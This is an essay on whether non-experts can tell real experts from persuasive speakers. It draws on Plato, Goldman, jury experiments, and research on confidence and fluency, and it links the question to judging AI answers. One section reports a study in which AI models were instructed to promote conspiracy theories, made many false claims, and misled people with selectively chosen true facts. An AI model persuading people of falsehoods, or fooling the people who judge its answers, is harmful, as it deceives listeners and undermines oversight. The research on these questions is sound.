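# Can Non-Experts Tell Real Expertise from Persuasion?

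## Judging experts without sharing their knowledge

Recognising experts means deciding whom to believe about a matter one cannot work out for oneself. Patients have to do this when two doctors recommend different treatments, and jurors when each side in a trial calls its own engineer. Voters have to do it on inflation and vaccines. More recently, so do people who grade the answers of AI systems in fields where the system is more capable than they are. They all have to accept or reject an answer based mostly on what they are told. The question is whether listeners who lack the knowledge themselves can distinguish people who know the answer from people who are merely good at convincing others.

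An expert here is someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can answer new questions in it correctly. The listener is a non-expert judge, usually called a "novice" by philosophers. This judge is a person, or in some AI research a weaker AI system, who must decide whether to accept an answer without being able to work it out alone. Plato approached the novice's problem in several ways in the fourth century BC, and philosophers have worried about it since.

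### Orators, sailors and pilots

In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, offers Socrates two proofs of the power of his art. He says he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see a patient who refused to take medicine or to let the surgeon cut or burn, and has persuaded the patient when the doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed in speech before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get the job if he wanted it.

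Gorgias treats persuading a patient and persuading an assembly as alike, but they are quite different. At the bedside, the doctor has already worked out the treatment and the orator only persuades the patient to take it, so the patient does well to give in. In the assembly, the orator takes the doctor's place. Yet the patient and the assembly both hear a good speech and find it convincing, and they can't tell from being convinced which case they are in.

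Gorgias concedes to Socrates that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only before a crowd ignorant of medicine, and would not outdo the doctor before an audience that knew the subject. Plato has Socrates conclude that someone who does not know will convince the ignorant better than someone who does. The orator doesn't need the facts, only a technique for seeming, to people who lack knowledge, to know more than the experts. This conclusion depends on orators really being more convincing than doctors, and the only evidence for that is Gorgias's boast about what he teaches. The exchange does show that a fluent speaker who lacks knowledge could persuade people better than a hesitant expert, but finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

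In the *Republic*, Plato adds a reason why the real expert may make a poor impression. He imagines a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than everyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, rather short-sighted and just as limited in his knowledge of navigation. None of the sailors has learned to steer, but they quarrel over the helm and beg the owner for command. They kill or throw overboard any rivals who persuade him, and they drug the owner or get him drunk. Once in charge, they praise as a master navigator whoever is best at getting the owner to give up the ship. The true pilot has to study the seasons, the sky, the winds and the stars, so the sailors call him a stargazer and a babbler.

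On this ship "navigator" has come to mean a man who is good at getting hold of the helm, so an owner who asked around for the best navigator would get the wrong name. The good pilot's work also looks like idleness to anyone who does not see what the stars have to do with steering. But the owner could ask the sailors who taught them to navigate, and when. None of them can say, and the owner needs no knowledge of navigation to notice that. The sailors could reply that the lack of a teacher proves nothing, since they insist that navigation cannot be taught and are prepared to cut to pieces anyone who says it can.

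Philosophers have complained that the parable assumes too much. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* reports Renford Bambrough's objection that comparisons with navigation and medicine beg the question, because they assume that experts can settle political questions as they settle questions in those crafts. Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, cites James Altham's related point that mastery of navigation gives nobody the right to decide where the ship should go. These are good objections to Plato's politics. They don't remove the problem of recognising experts, but they limit it to questions that have a right answer and that some people are better placed than others to get right, such as whether the ship can clear the rocks. Which port the passengers ought to prefer is not obviously a question of this kind.

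### Can only a doctor test a doctor?

So far Plato has shown people without knowledge choosing badly. His *Charmides* (trans. Lamb, 1927) contains an argument that they could not have chosen well except by luck. Socrates is discussing temperance with Critias, who has defined it as a "science of science", a knowledge whose only subject is knowledge itself. Someone who had it could supposedly tell who knows things and who does not. Socrates asks whether such a person, with no medical training, could tell a real doctor from a pretender. His argument runs roughly as follows.

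1. What makes medicine the particular science it is, and not some other, is its subject: health and disease.
2. So anyone who wants to test a claim to medicine must question and observe the claimant on matters of health and disease.
3. To complete the test, the examiner must judge whether what the claimant says on those matters is true and whether what the claimant does is right.
4. Only someone who has the art of medicine can judge that.
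5. Therefore only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender.

On this argument, only doctors can pick out a good doctor, though they have the least need to, and the same holds for every other craft. Socrates says that if people could recognise knowledge in others, they would give each task to someone who understood it, and a household or city run this way would make no errors. If the argument is right, people cannot do this for crafts they don't know themselves.

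The argument relies mainly on the premise that only a doctor can judge the claimant's words and actions, which is less secure than it looks. It may take a doctor to say whether an explanation of a fever is true, but it does not obviously take one to see that the fever has gone. A defender of the argument can answer that fevers often go away by themselves, so a patient who credits the doctor may be crediting luck. But that shows only that the patient's evidence is weaker than a colleague's inspection would be. The argument is hard to resist if "tell a doctor from a pretender" means to certify the doctor with a fellow doctor's assurance. But it does not show that patients can't do this in the weaker sense of doing better than chance, which is still useful to someone with a fever.

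Aristotle challenged the same premise with a different argument. Lane explains that he considered the view that only doctors should assess doctors and replied that medical competence comes in levels. Some people have a general education in the subject, some are ordinary practitioners, and some are masters, and people at any of these levels can judge a master. Lane compares them to gymnastics judges who never reached the standard of the gymnasts they score. This argument seems right, and it matters for anyone who can get a little training before deciding, though it is less helpful to a patient who has none.

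The argument is also awkward for Socrates himself. In many of Plato's dialogues, he cross-examines people who claim to know something while denying that he knows it himself. In the *Laches*, for instance, he questions two generals about courage and finds their accounts inadequate. If only someone who has mastered a subject can test another person's claim to it, it is unclear what his questioning could accomplish.

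Lane argues that Socrates was looking for self-contradiction. An examiner can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which is true. If a claimant can't keep defending an account once it conflicts with other things they accept, then in Lane's view they are probably not an expert. This gives outsiders a real test, but passing it is only weak evidence of expertise, because a false account can be consistent and a practised speaker will take care to keep it so. The test can also wrongly reject an expert. A general might know exactly when to hold the line and still contradict himself when defining courage.

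Henry (2023) argues more boldly in *Socrates the Expert* that Socrates does have an expertise, in recognising experts, and a procedure for deciding who is one. Any answer of this kind faces the difficulty that it requires a skill of recognising knowledge that does not include the knowledge recognised, which is close to what the *Charmides* argument was meant to rule out.

### Blind trust and reasons for trust

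The modern discussion starts from how much people believe on someone else's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists several things he believes without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a certain medical type. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to do it for all.

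For many such beliefs, a layperson lacks competence as well as time. Hardwig describes someone who has not carried out the inquiry that supports the belief, is not competent to do so and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig uses himself as an example. He can follow studies of how mass media affect voters, but he does not know enough about social science research methods to judge whether the studies are any good. He cannot read the books on relativity at all, and after failing to master first-year calculus, he doubts that he ever could.

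Hardwig thinks these beliefs can be rational. On his account, it is enough that the layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the proposition. This is an odd sort of reason, because he doesn't count it as evidence for the proposition itself. An expert's experiments bear on whether smoking causes cancer, but a layperson's discovery that the expert has done them adds nothing to that evidence, so the layperson depends on the expert.

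B can do little to check. Hardwig says B could expose some quacks by asking the right questions, but "only the more obvious ones". To confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent, B would generally have to know what doctors know, which is a softer form of the *Charmides* argument. He can ask other doctors, but then he depends on them too. Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. In a second paper, from 1991, he described the layperson's trust as blind, or at least partly blind. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* summarises his position by then as the view that individuals know such things "vicariously", without possessing the justification themselves.

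The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to the word "blind". He grants that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion. But the novice may have other reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or that one expert has better reasons than another. In one of his examples, a person sits in a parked car with eyes closed and hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener may be entitled to believe the descriptions. The listener then looks and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The listener is no longer entitled to believe the descriptions, despite having learned nothing new about the cars that had already gone by. Facts about the speaker can therefore settle whether to believe the speaker, and the listener was able to find them out.

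Goldman overstates the disagreement. His R* looks very much like Hardwig's own formula, in which B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig mostly takes B's reasons for granted. In a footnote he mentions the "excruciating" practical problem of identifying the real experts and asks what a patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should do. He says only that the patient should not make his own diagnosis, then sets aside the problem, which Goldman takes up.

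In Alvin Goldman's novice/two-expert problem, two people who both claim expertise give incompatible answers, and a novice must decide whether one of them deserves more trust on the question. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to retrain. Scientists judge colleagues partly by checking how often their colleagues' views match their own, but the novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use as a yardstick. Nor can the novice settle the matter by accepting, as some philosophers do, that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have reason not to, because that entitlement covers both speakers, who cannot both be right.

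Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still have.

- The novice can listen to the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's.
- The novice can find out how many other experts agree with each side.
- The novice can look at how third parties rate the two experts, including the ratings that lie behind degrees and professional licences.
- The novice can ask whether either expert has an interest or a bias that might distort her answer.
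- The novice can check how often each expert has been right in the past.

He thinks past results may be the best of these, and that all of them can fail. His overall verdict is "decidedly mixed".

Some philosophers think that even this gives the novice too much credit. Miller and Freiman describe a defence of Hardwig that Miller published in 2015. Scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and colleagues and the public believe them. Suppose two listeners each trust a different scientist on the same grounds of reputation, record and apparent sincerity, but only one of the scientists has the evidence the claim requires. The listeners cannot see any difference, yet only the one who trusts that scientist gains knowledge. Miller infers that the justification that makes the difference must lie in the scientist, not in the listener.

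Whatever the right account of knowledge is, the example shows that reasons of Goldman's type are sometimes present when the expert is wrong. To help somebody choose a doctor, such reasons need to be present more often when the expert is right.

### What the judge is missing

The definition of an expert given at the start is based on Goldman's. It concerns what a person really knows, so it separates experts from people who only have the reputation. Hardwig ties the word less closely to truth. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out a sustained and relevant inquiry, and whose views are therefore less likely to be mistaken.

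Thomas Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, objects to definitions that rest on true belief. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but whose close friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, immediately answers any question Max asks him. Max can therefore form true beliefs on almost any mathematical question, but he is clearly not a mathematician. Grundmann prefers to say that experts have more evidence than most people, reason from it more reliably, and are sufficiently competent as a result. This may well be a better account of the word "expert", but someone who only wants a correct answer would do about as well asking Max as asking Andrew. Goldman's definition is adequate here because this section is about whether answers are right.

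Grundmann's version also suggests two ways in which a judge can fall short of an expert. There is an information gap when the expert has seen evidence that the judge has not, though the judge could understand it. Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses is a pure case. A juror did not see the crime, but anyone with working eyes who had stood where the witness stood would know what the witness knows. There is an ability gap when the judge has the same evidence but cannot reason from it as well. Hardwig is in this position when he reads a study of voters, because having the same pages as the political scientist does not help him.

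Most real cases mix an information gap with an ability gap. A cardiologist has examined the patient and has also spent years learning what the findings mean. But the two gaps need different remedies. Experts can close an information gap by sharing everything they have seen, not just the parts that favor their case. An ability gap remains even then. The difference also matters for experiments. A researcher can easily create an information gap by hiding a document from the judge, but a method that helps that judge may not help one who read the document but did not understand it.

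Goldman also distinguishes between esoteric statements, which a judge cannot now check, and exoteric ones, which the judge can. Most patients cannot check whether a blood test indicates a particular disease, so that claim is esoteric for them, but the claim that the doctor gave a different diagnosis last week is exoteric. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today can only guess whether it is true, but people in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. The *Charmides* argument assumes that everything relevant to a doctor's competence is esoteric for everyone except doctors. All five of Goldman's sources depend on finding something exoteric that goes along with being right.

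### Measuring how well a judge does

We can measure how closely persuasiveness is related to correctness. Suppose a judge hears 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, each with an explanation in its favour, and accepts 90 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones. The judge has correctly accepted 90 answers and correctly rejected 30, so 120 of the 200 verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 60%.

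Accuracy combines discrimination with the judge's general readiness to say yes, and the two are better kept separate. Discrimination is the percentage of right answers the judge accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers the judge accepts. This judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so discrimination is 20 percentage points. It would be zero for a judge who accepted everything and, on average, for one who tossed a coin. Accepting a wrong answer is called a false acceptance, so this judge's false acceptance rate is 70%.

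In a more realistic setting, most of the answers the same judge hears would be right, say 80% of 1,000.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All answers | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 answers that the judge accepts, 720 are right, so the judge's acceptance raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 84%. Rejection is more informative but still weak evidence, since 80 of the 140 rejected answers are right, which means a rejected answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

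The judge's accuracy has risen to 78% (720 plus 60, out of 1,000) only because the mix of answers has changed, not because the judge has improved. Anyone could score 80% by accepting every answer. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right.

Goldman uses the standard rule for this kind of reasoning when he considers how strongly agreement among experts supports a claim. The rule divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. When this judge accepts an answer, the ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.29. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the answer then become about 5.1 to 1, which is the same 84% as before.

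The ratio also shows why interpreting discrimination requires the false acceptance rate. A much stricter judge might accept 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The discrimination is the same 20 points, but the ratio is now 3, and an answer that this judge accepts has about a 92% chance of being right. However, the judge also rejects 560 of the 800 right answers, which may be acceptable to a patient who has time to seek another opinion but may not be to one who needs treatment tonight.

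If Gorgias presented all 1,000 answers, right and wrong, persuasively enough, the easy-going judge would accept every one. The judge would then accept 100% of the right answers instead of 90%, which would look like progress to anyone who counted only the patients who took their medicine. But the judge would also accept 100% of the wrong answers. Discrimination would fall to zero, and an accepted answer would be right 80% of the time, the same as an answer picked at random.

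## Following the expert's argument

The most natural way to judge an expert is to ask for her reasons and check whether they are sound. Goldman distinguishes two ways that hearing an argument can give a non-expert grounds for believing its conclusion.

In direct argumentative justification, the listener gains good reasons to accept the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. A pupil who follows a proof line by line has such reasons and hardly needs to trust the teacher any more. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener cannot assess the argument itself but infers from the way the expert argues that she probably knows more than her opponent and is therefore probably right.

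Direct justification is hard to get from a real expert because so many of her premises are esoteric. Most jurors won't understand a witness who reports hepatomegaly in rats. If she says that the rats had enlarged livers, the jurors will understand her, but they haven't examined the rats themselves. Jurors who believe her must still decide how much this shows about cancer in a factory worker, and the other side's expert will say that it shows very little.

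Indirect justification requires less of the listener. Suppose the first expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the second presents, but the second never rebuts anything the first says. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He thinks a novice who cannot tell whether any of the rebuttals are sound may still reasonably treat it as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick and smooth replies may also suggest mastery, but he trusts them much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He calls the proper use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter".

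His warning about polish also applies to rebuttals. The novice can see that the first expert replied but can't tell whether she replied well. Someone who always has an answer may know the field well or may be willing to make answers up. Counting rebuttals therefore helps only if people who are wrong find it harder to produce plausible ones. That is probably true when two honest colleagues argue without preparation, but less so when a paid witness has had weeks to prepare.

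It is also unclear how often listeners draw Goldman's inference. Parrott and colleagues varied how knowledgeable an expert witness seemed to mock jurors, people who judge a simulated trial for research. They expected jurors to find the more knowledgeable expert more credible and to agree with that expert more. But the only effect was that jurors found the expert who seemed less knowledgeable more likeable.

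### When the truth wins

Some psychologists are much more hopeful about direct justification. In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that people have mental abilities for "epistemic vigilance", which protect them from being misinformed. Part of the argument is evolutionary. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would gain by misleading them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. People still listen to each other, so they must on the whole be able to filter what they hear. This is a reasonable argument about the kinds of things people have always told each other, such as where to find food or who has stolen something, but it gives much less reason to expect good filters for claims about radiology.

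Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since defended the view. In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), he and Sperber said that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own opinions, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's reasons. Mercier infers that reasoning works better when people disagree more, because they then spend more of their effort on evaluation.

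The best evidence comes from short puzzles. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. After answering, each student read another participant's argument, printed on paper so that tone of voice could not affect the result. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

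The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, since those students had already solved the problem and were hardly novices about it. A control in a later experiment provides stronger evidence. In that experiment's puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

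Of 50 people who got this puzzle wrong, 21 (42%) changed their minds after reading arguments for both answers. The researchers then altered the question to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person. This made "cannot be determined" the correct answer and the argument for "yes" invalid, though that argument mentions the same people and sounds similar. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it. Because the easy answer was now correct, most of the 26 had probably not thought any harder than the people who failed the original puzzle. In the terms of the previous section, these listeners had a discrimination of about 38 percentage points and a false acceptance rate of 4%.

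Discussion works even better than a printed argument. When 98 students in Switzerland tried the original Linda puzzle, 22% of those in the final analysis solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after talking in groups of three to five. In all 11 of the analysed groups where somebody had already found the answer, the group adopted it. In five of them, a single member won over others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. (The researchers left out a group that abandoned the right answer on the grounds that a widower, say, might not clearly count as either married or unmarried.)

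Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". It seems to depend on people giving reasons, not just seeing the right answer. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier) found that a correct but counter-intuitive answer spread through large groups when members could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

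The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis argued in 1986 that a correct answer wins over a group only on questions where it can be demonstrated. The group must share a system, such as arithmetic, within which an answer can be shown to be correct. The member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to show it, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Trouche and colleagues describe a case where the last condition failed. Thirteen-year-olds discussed a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, which they had presumably never studied, and they did worse afterwards than before. The children with the wrong answer may well have had the more sensible arguments, given what the group knew.

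### Mock jurors and flawed studies

Jurors listening to an expert are often more like those thirteen-year-olds than like the students with the Linda puzzle. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, tested 248 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a lawsuit over a hostile workplace, in which an expert described her own study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements and were then interviewed by a woman who did not know which they had seen. Each of the other versions had one flaw.

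- With no control group, all the men saw sexualised advertisements, so there was nobody to compare them with.
- With a confound, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so any difference between the groups might have been due to the interviewer.
- With experimenter bias, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen.

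The jurors rated the evidence and the expert lower only when the control group was missing. None of the flaws affected their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, tested whether jurors miss the relevant details, using 223 people and a different case, a child abuse trial. The expert for the defence had studied how suggestive questions distort children's memories. In the confounded version, his assistant asked some children neutral questions about the main events and others suggestive questions about minor details, so nobody could tell whether the suggestion or the detail had caused the errors. Of the people who read this version, 86% correctly reported that only the children in the suggestive interview had been asked about minor details. But they did not rate the study significantly lower than others rated the sound version. On a seven-point scale, the sound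 study averaged 4.85, the one without a control group 3.77, the confounded one 4.28 and the one with a biased interviewer 4.32. The confounded and biased versions averaged about half a point below the sound one, so the jurors may have been slightly sensitive to these flaws, and the experiment may have been too small to show it.

These jurors had an ability gap. They knew the relevant facts about the study but did not see that those facts made it unsound. Judges fared no better in an earlier experiment that McAuliff and Duckworth describe. Of the judges who read about a sound study, 17% would have admitted the testimony, as would 17% of those who read about a confounded study and 24% of those who read about one with a biased interviewer.

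Explaining the terms beforehand may not be enough either. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave participants a glossary of research methods and required them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Laypeople then had more confidence in a memory study with about 1,000 participants than in one with about 10, by roughly 16 points out of 100 in one experiment and 10 in another. But they had no more confidence in a replication, which repeats an earlier study, or in a meta-analysis, which combines many. People with doctorates had more confidence in both, but only by 5 to 7 points. None of these features changed how guilty either group thought a defendant was.

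When jurors cannot follow the argument, they may judge the expert by other signs. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His expert gave the same evidence in either technical or plain language, and had either outstanding or more modest credentials. The defence expert was always highly qualified and hard to follow. The jurors then estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer.

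| | Outstanding credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testimony | 96% | 49% |
| Plain testimony | 53% | 70% |

With technical testimony, outstanding credentials nearly doubled the estimate. With plain testimony, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, but not to a statistically significant degree. The verdicts are weaker evidence than the estimates. After technical testimony, 91% of jurors sided with the worker when his expert had outstanding credentials, and 64% did when the expert's credentials were modest. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this gap, but with only 12 and 16 jurors in the two groups, it should be about 0.18, which means the gap could easily be due to chance.

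In the experiment, stronger credentials no longer made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was in plain words. This cannot show that jurors judged the argument on its merits, because the argument was equally good in every version. They might have accepted a bad argument just as readily if it had been put plainly.

Jurors may not know when they have stopped following an expert's argument. In *You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025), participants who were told that an expert understood a piece of scientific information were more likely to say they understood it themselves, even when the science was fake. In a second experiment, which used a mock court hearing with 396 people, the same effect also made the expert witness seem more credible. A listener's feeling of having followed an argument is therefore poor evidence of direct justification.

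### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The puzzle experiments used arguments by ordinary people, and the jurors heard one prepared piece of testimony. An AI system can argue for almost anything and adapt to the listener's replies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used such systems to test whether true conclusions have an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so listeners who could follow the arguments well should have changed their ratings more when the model argued against the theory.

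The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, with similar results. In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it, and said they had learned more from them.

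| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

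The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People who heard arguments for a theory typically came to think it might be true, while a smaller number of those who heard arguments against it gave it up almost entirely.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points after they heard the case for it, whichever model was used. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might be passing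 on something false.

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. This shows that the false beliefs could be corrected, but it is weaker evidence that people can judge arguments. The participants had no better means of checking the second conversation than the first, and nobody tested whether a false correction would have worked as well on people who had heard the truth.

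Changing the speaker had the largest effect. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for a theory then raised belief by about two-thirds less, while its arguments against worked about as well as before. The reduction was partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. But even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect of the standard model. Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2, one of the four models in the last experiment, mostly argued against the theories it had been told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

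### Can the listener check each step?

Goldman's definition of direct justification suggests why people do well on the puzzles and badly elsewhere. A listener has to be able to check both the premises and how well they support the conclusion. With the Linda puzzle, the premises are printed on the page, and anyone can try the two possibilities. McAuliff and Duckworth's jurors had the premises but could not judge how well they supported the conclusion. Many people who talked to the AI models could see that the evidence, if real, would support the theory, but they could not tell during the conversation whether the model had invented it.

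This explanation also fits some of the more detailed results. The one flaw of the three that jurors noticed, a missing control group, is also the easiest to notice, since it takes little training to ask "compared with what?" When GPT-4o had to be accurate, its listeners could rely on its premises much more, and the true side gained an advantage. Arguments against the theory were still about 3 points more effective than arguments for it in an exploratory comparison that excluded conversations where the model would not promote the theory.

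But people who can check an argument do not always check it or accept the result. In the bat-and-ball experiment, students stuck to a wrong answer in 22 of 40 cases after reading a very short, correct argument. Trouche and colleagues also gave French ten-year-olds a problem about a stamp collector, which they could solve by adding and subtracting the price of each deal in turn. The children who got it right could explain why, yet only 8 of the 13 groups that included such a child adopted the right answer, perhaps because the others found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

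A more serious difficulty is that an argument can reach a false conclusion even when every step is true. Even in the quarter of conversations where the models' claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. A model can emphasise suspicious facts and leave out the context that explains them, so a fact-checker checking each claim might find nothing to correct.

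The Linda puzzle leaves no room for paltering because its argument is deductive. Once the listener sees that the answer is yes whether or not Linda is married, no other fact about her could change it. Arguments about medicine, history or the economy are rarely like this, since one further fact can undo them. A patient could check every sentence of a leaflet recommending an operation, find them all true, and still be misled because the leaflet does not mention that most people recover without the operation. To notice the omission, the patient would have to know something that is not in the leaflet, or hear from someone who does.

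## Confidence, fluency and technical language

Listeners who cannot check an argument can still notice how the speaker delivers it. Someone who answers at once, in a steady voice and with the right technical words, seems more likely to know the subject than someone who hesitates. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident speaker is more likely to be right.

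It is often sensible to assume that a confident person knows more than a hesitant one. If two friends are trying to remember which street a restaurant is on, and one is sure while the other is guessing, they should go where the sure one says. People who remember a street usually feel more certain than people who are guessing, and neither friend gains by faking certainty, since they would both end up on the wrong street.

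Suppose a speaker sounds certain on 80% of the questions she gets right and 30% of those she gets wrong. A listener who starts out giving her a 50% chance of being right should raise it to about 73% when she sounds certain. If she learned to sound certain about everything, the chance should stay at 50%. A listener who accepted her answers whenever she sounded certain would then accept all of them, right or wrong, and his discrimination would fall from 50 percentage points to zero.

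Briony Pulford, Andrew Colman and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic under favourable conditions in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018). Pairs of participants talked to each other and then tried to identify a target, such as a face or a geometric shape. Only one member of each pair had good information about the target, and both gained if they chose correctly. The better-informed members tended to be more confident, and their confidence tended to persuade their partners. The effect was similar whether the pairs talked face to face or through a computer, which suggests that it depended more on what people said than on their posture or tone of voice.

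In that experiment, the confident people had better information and no reason to bluff. Paul Price and Eric Stone studied a less favourable case in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004). Participants compared two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that fitted the results, while the other gave more extreme ones that the results did not justify. Participants tended to prefer the extreme adviser and to think he knew more.

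### When speakers pay for being wrong

Overconfidence should be less of a problem if speakers suffer for it. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors at first considered a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. But when both witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, the one who had been confident about it lost more credibility, and could end up less credible than the hesitant one. The jurors seem to have considered whether the witness could tell what she knew from what she didn't, as they should.

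This protection has a large gap, because it doesn't cover overconfidence that people show without stating it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and other colleagues had participants judge possible advisers or collaborators, then told them how well those people had really performed. Participants came to view people who had put their overconfidence into words less favourably than cautious people, but they still preferred those who had shown it only through their manner to the cautious ones. A firm voice and a straight back are harder to hold against someone than the statement "I'm certain", because they don't commit the speaker to anything.

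The penalty also applies only if the listener finds out about the error. A patient whose back pain goes away by itself may never learn that the confident diagnosis was wrong. And a penalty does not deter speakers who are sincerely mistaken. A man who has been convinced for twenty years that he has refuted relativity will sound sure of it whatever the penalty.

Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argued in 1998 that a witness's demeanour is an especially unreliable guide when there is a lucrative market for demeanour. Lawyers on both sides can choose experts who come across well and then coach them. Even without coaching, this selection would cause most of the problem. If fifty engineers are qualified to testify and four of them think a bridge was safe, the bridge's owner needs only one of the four to be good with juries. The jury then sees one impressive engineer on each side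 and has no way of knowing about the other forty-eight.

Demeanour is a better guide to honesty than to competence, and it may not be a good guide even to honesty. An ordinary eyewitness mainly has to report what she saw, so a juror who could tell that she was sincere would learn a lot. The juror would learn less from knowing that an expert was sincere, because a sincere expert can still misread the data.

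### Enjoyable lectures

*The Doctor Fox Lecture*, published in 1973 by Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, is the best-known demonstration that a speaker's manner can be mistaken for knowledge. The researchers hired an actor who knew nothing about the subject to lecture on "mathematical game theory as applied to physician education". They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, gave him an impressive but fictitious CV, and coached him to use double talk, invented words and contradictions in both the talk and the question period, while being warm and telling jokes.

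The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, saw the speaker either live or on video. They gave him mostly favourable ratings on a short questionnaire. Everyone in the live audience said he had stimulated their thinking, as did about nine in ten of those who saw the recording. One viewer said they had read his publications.

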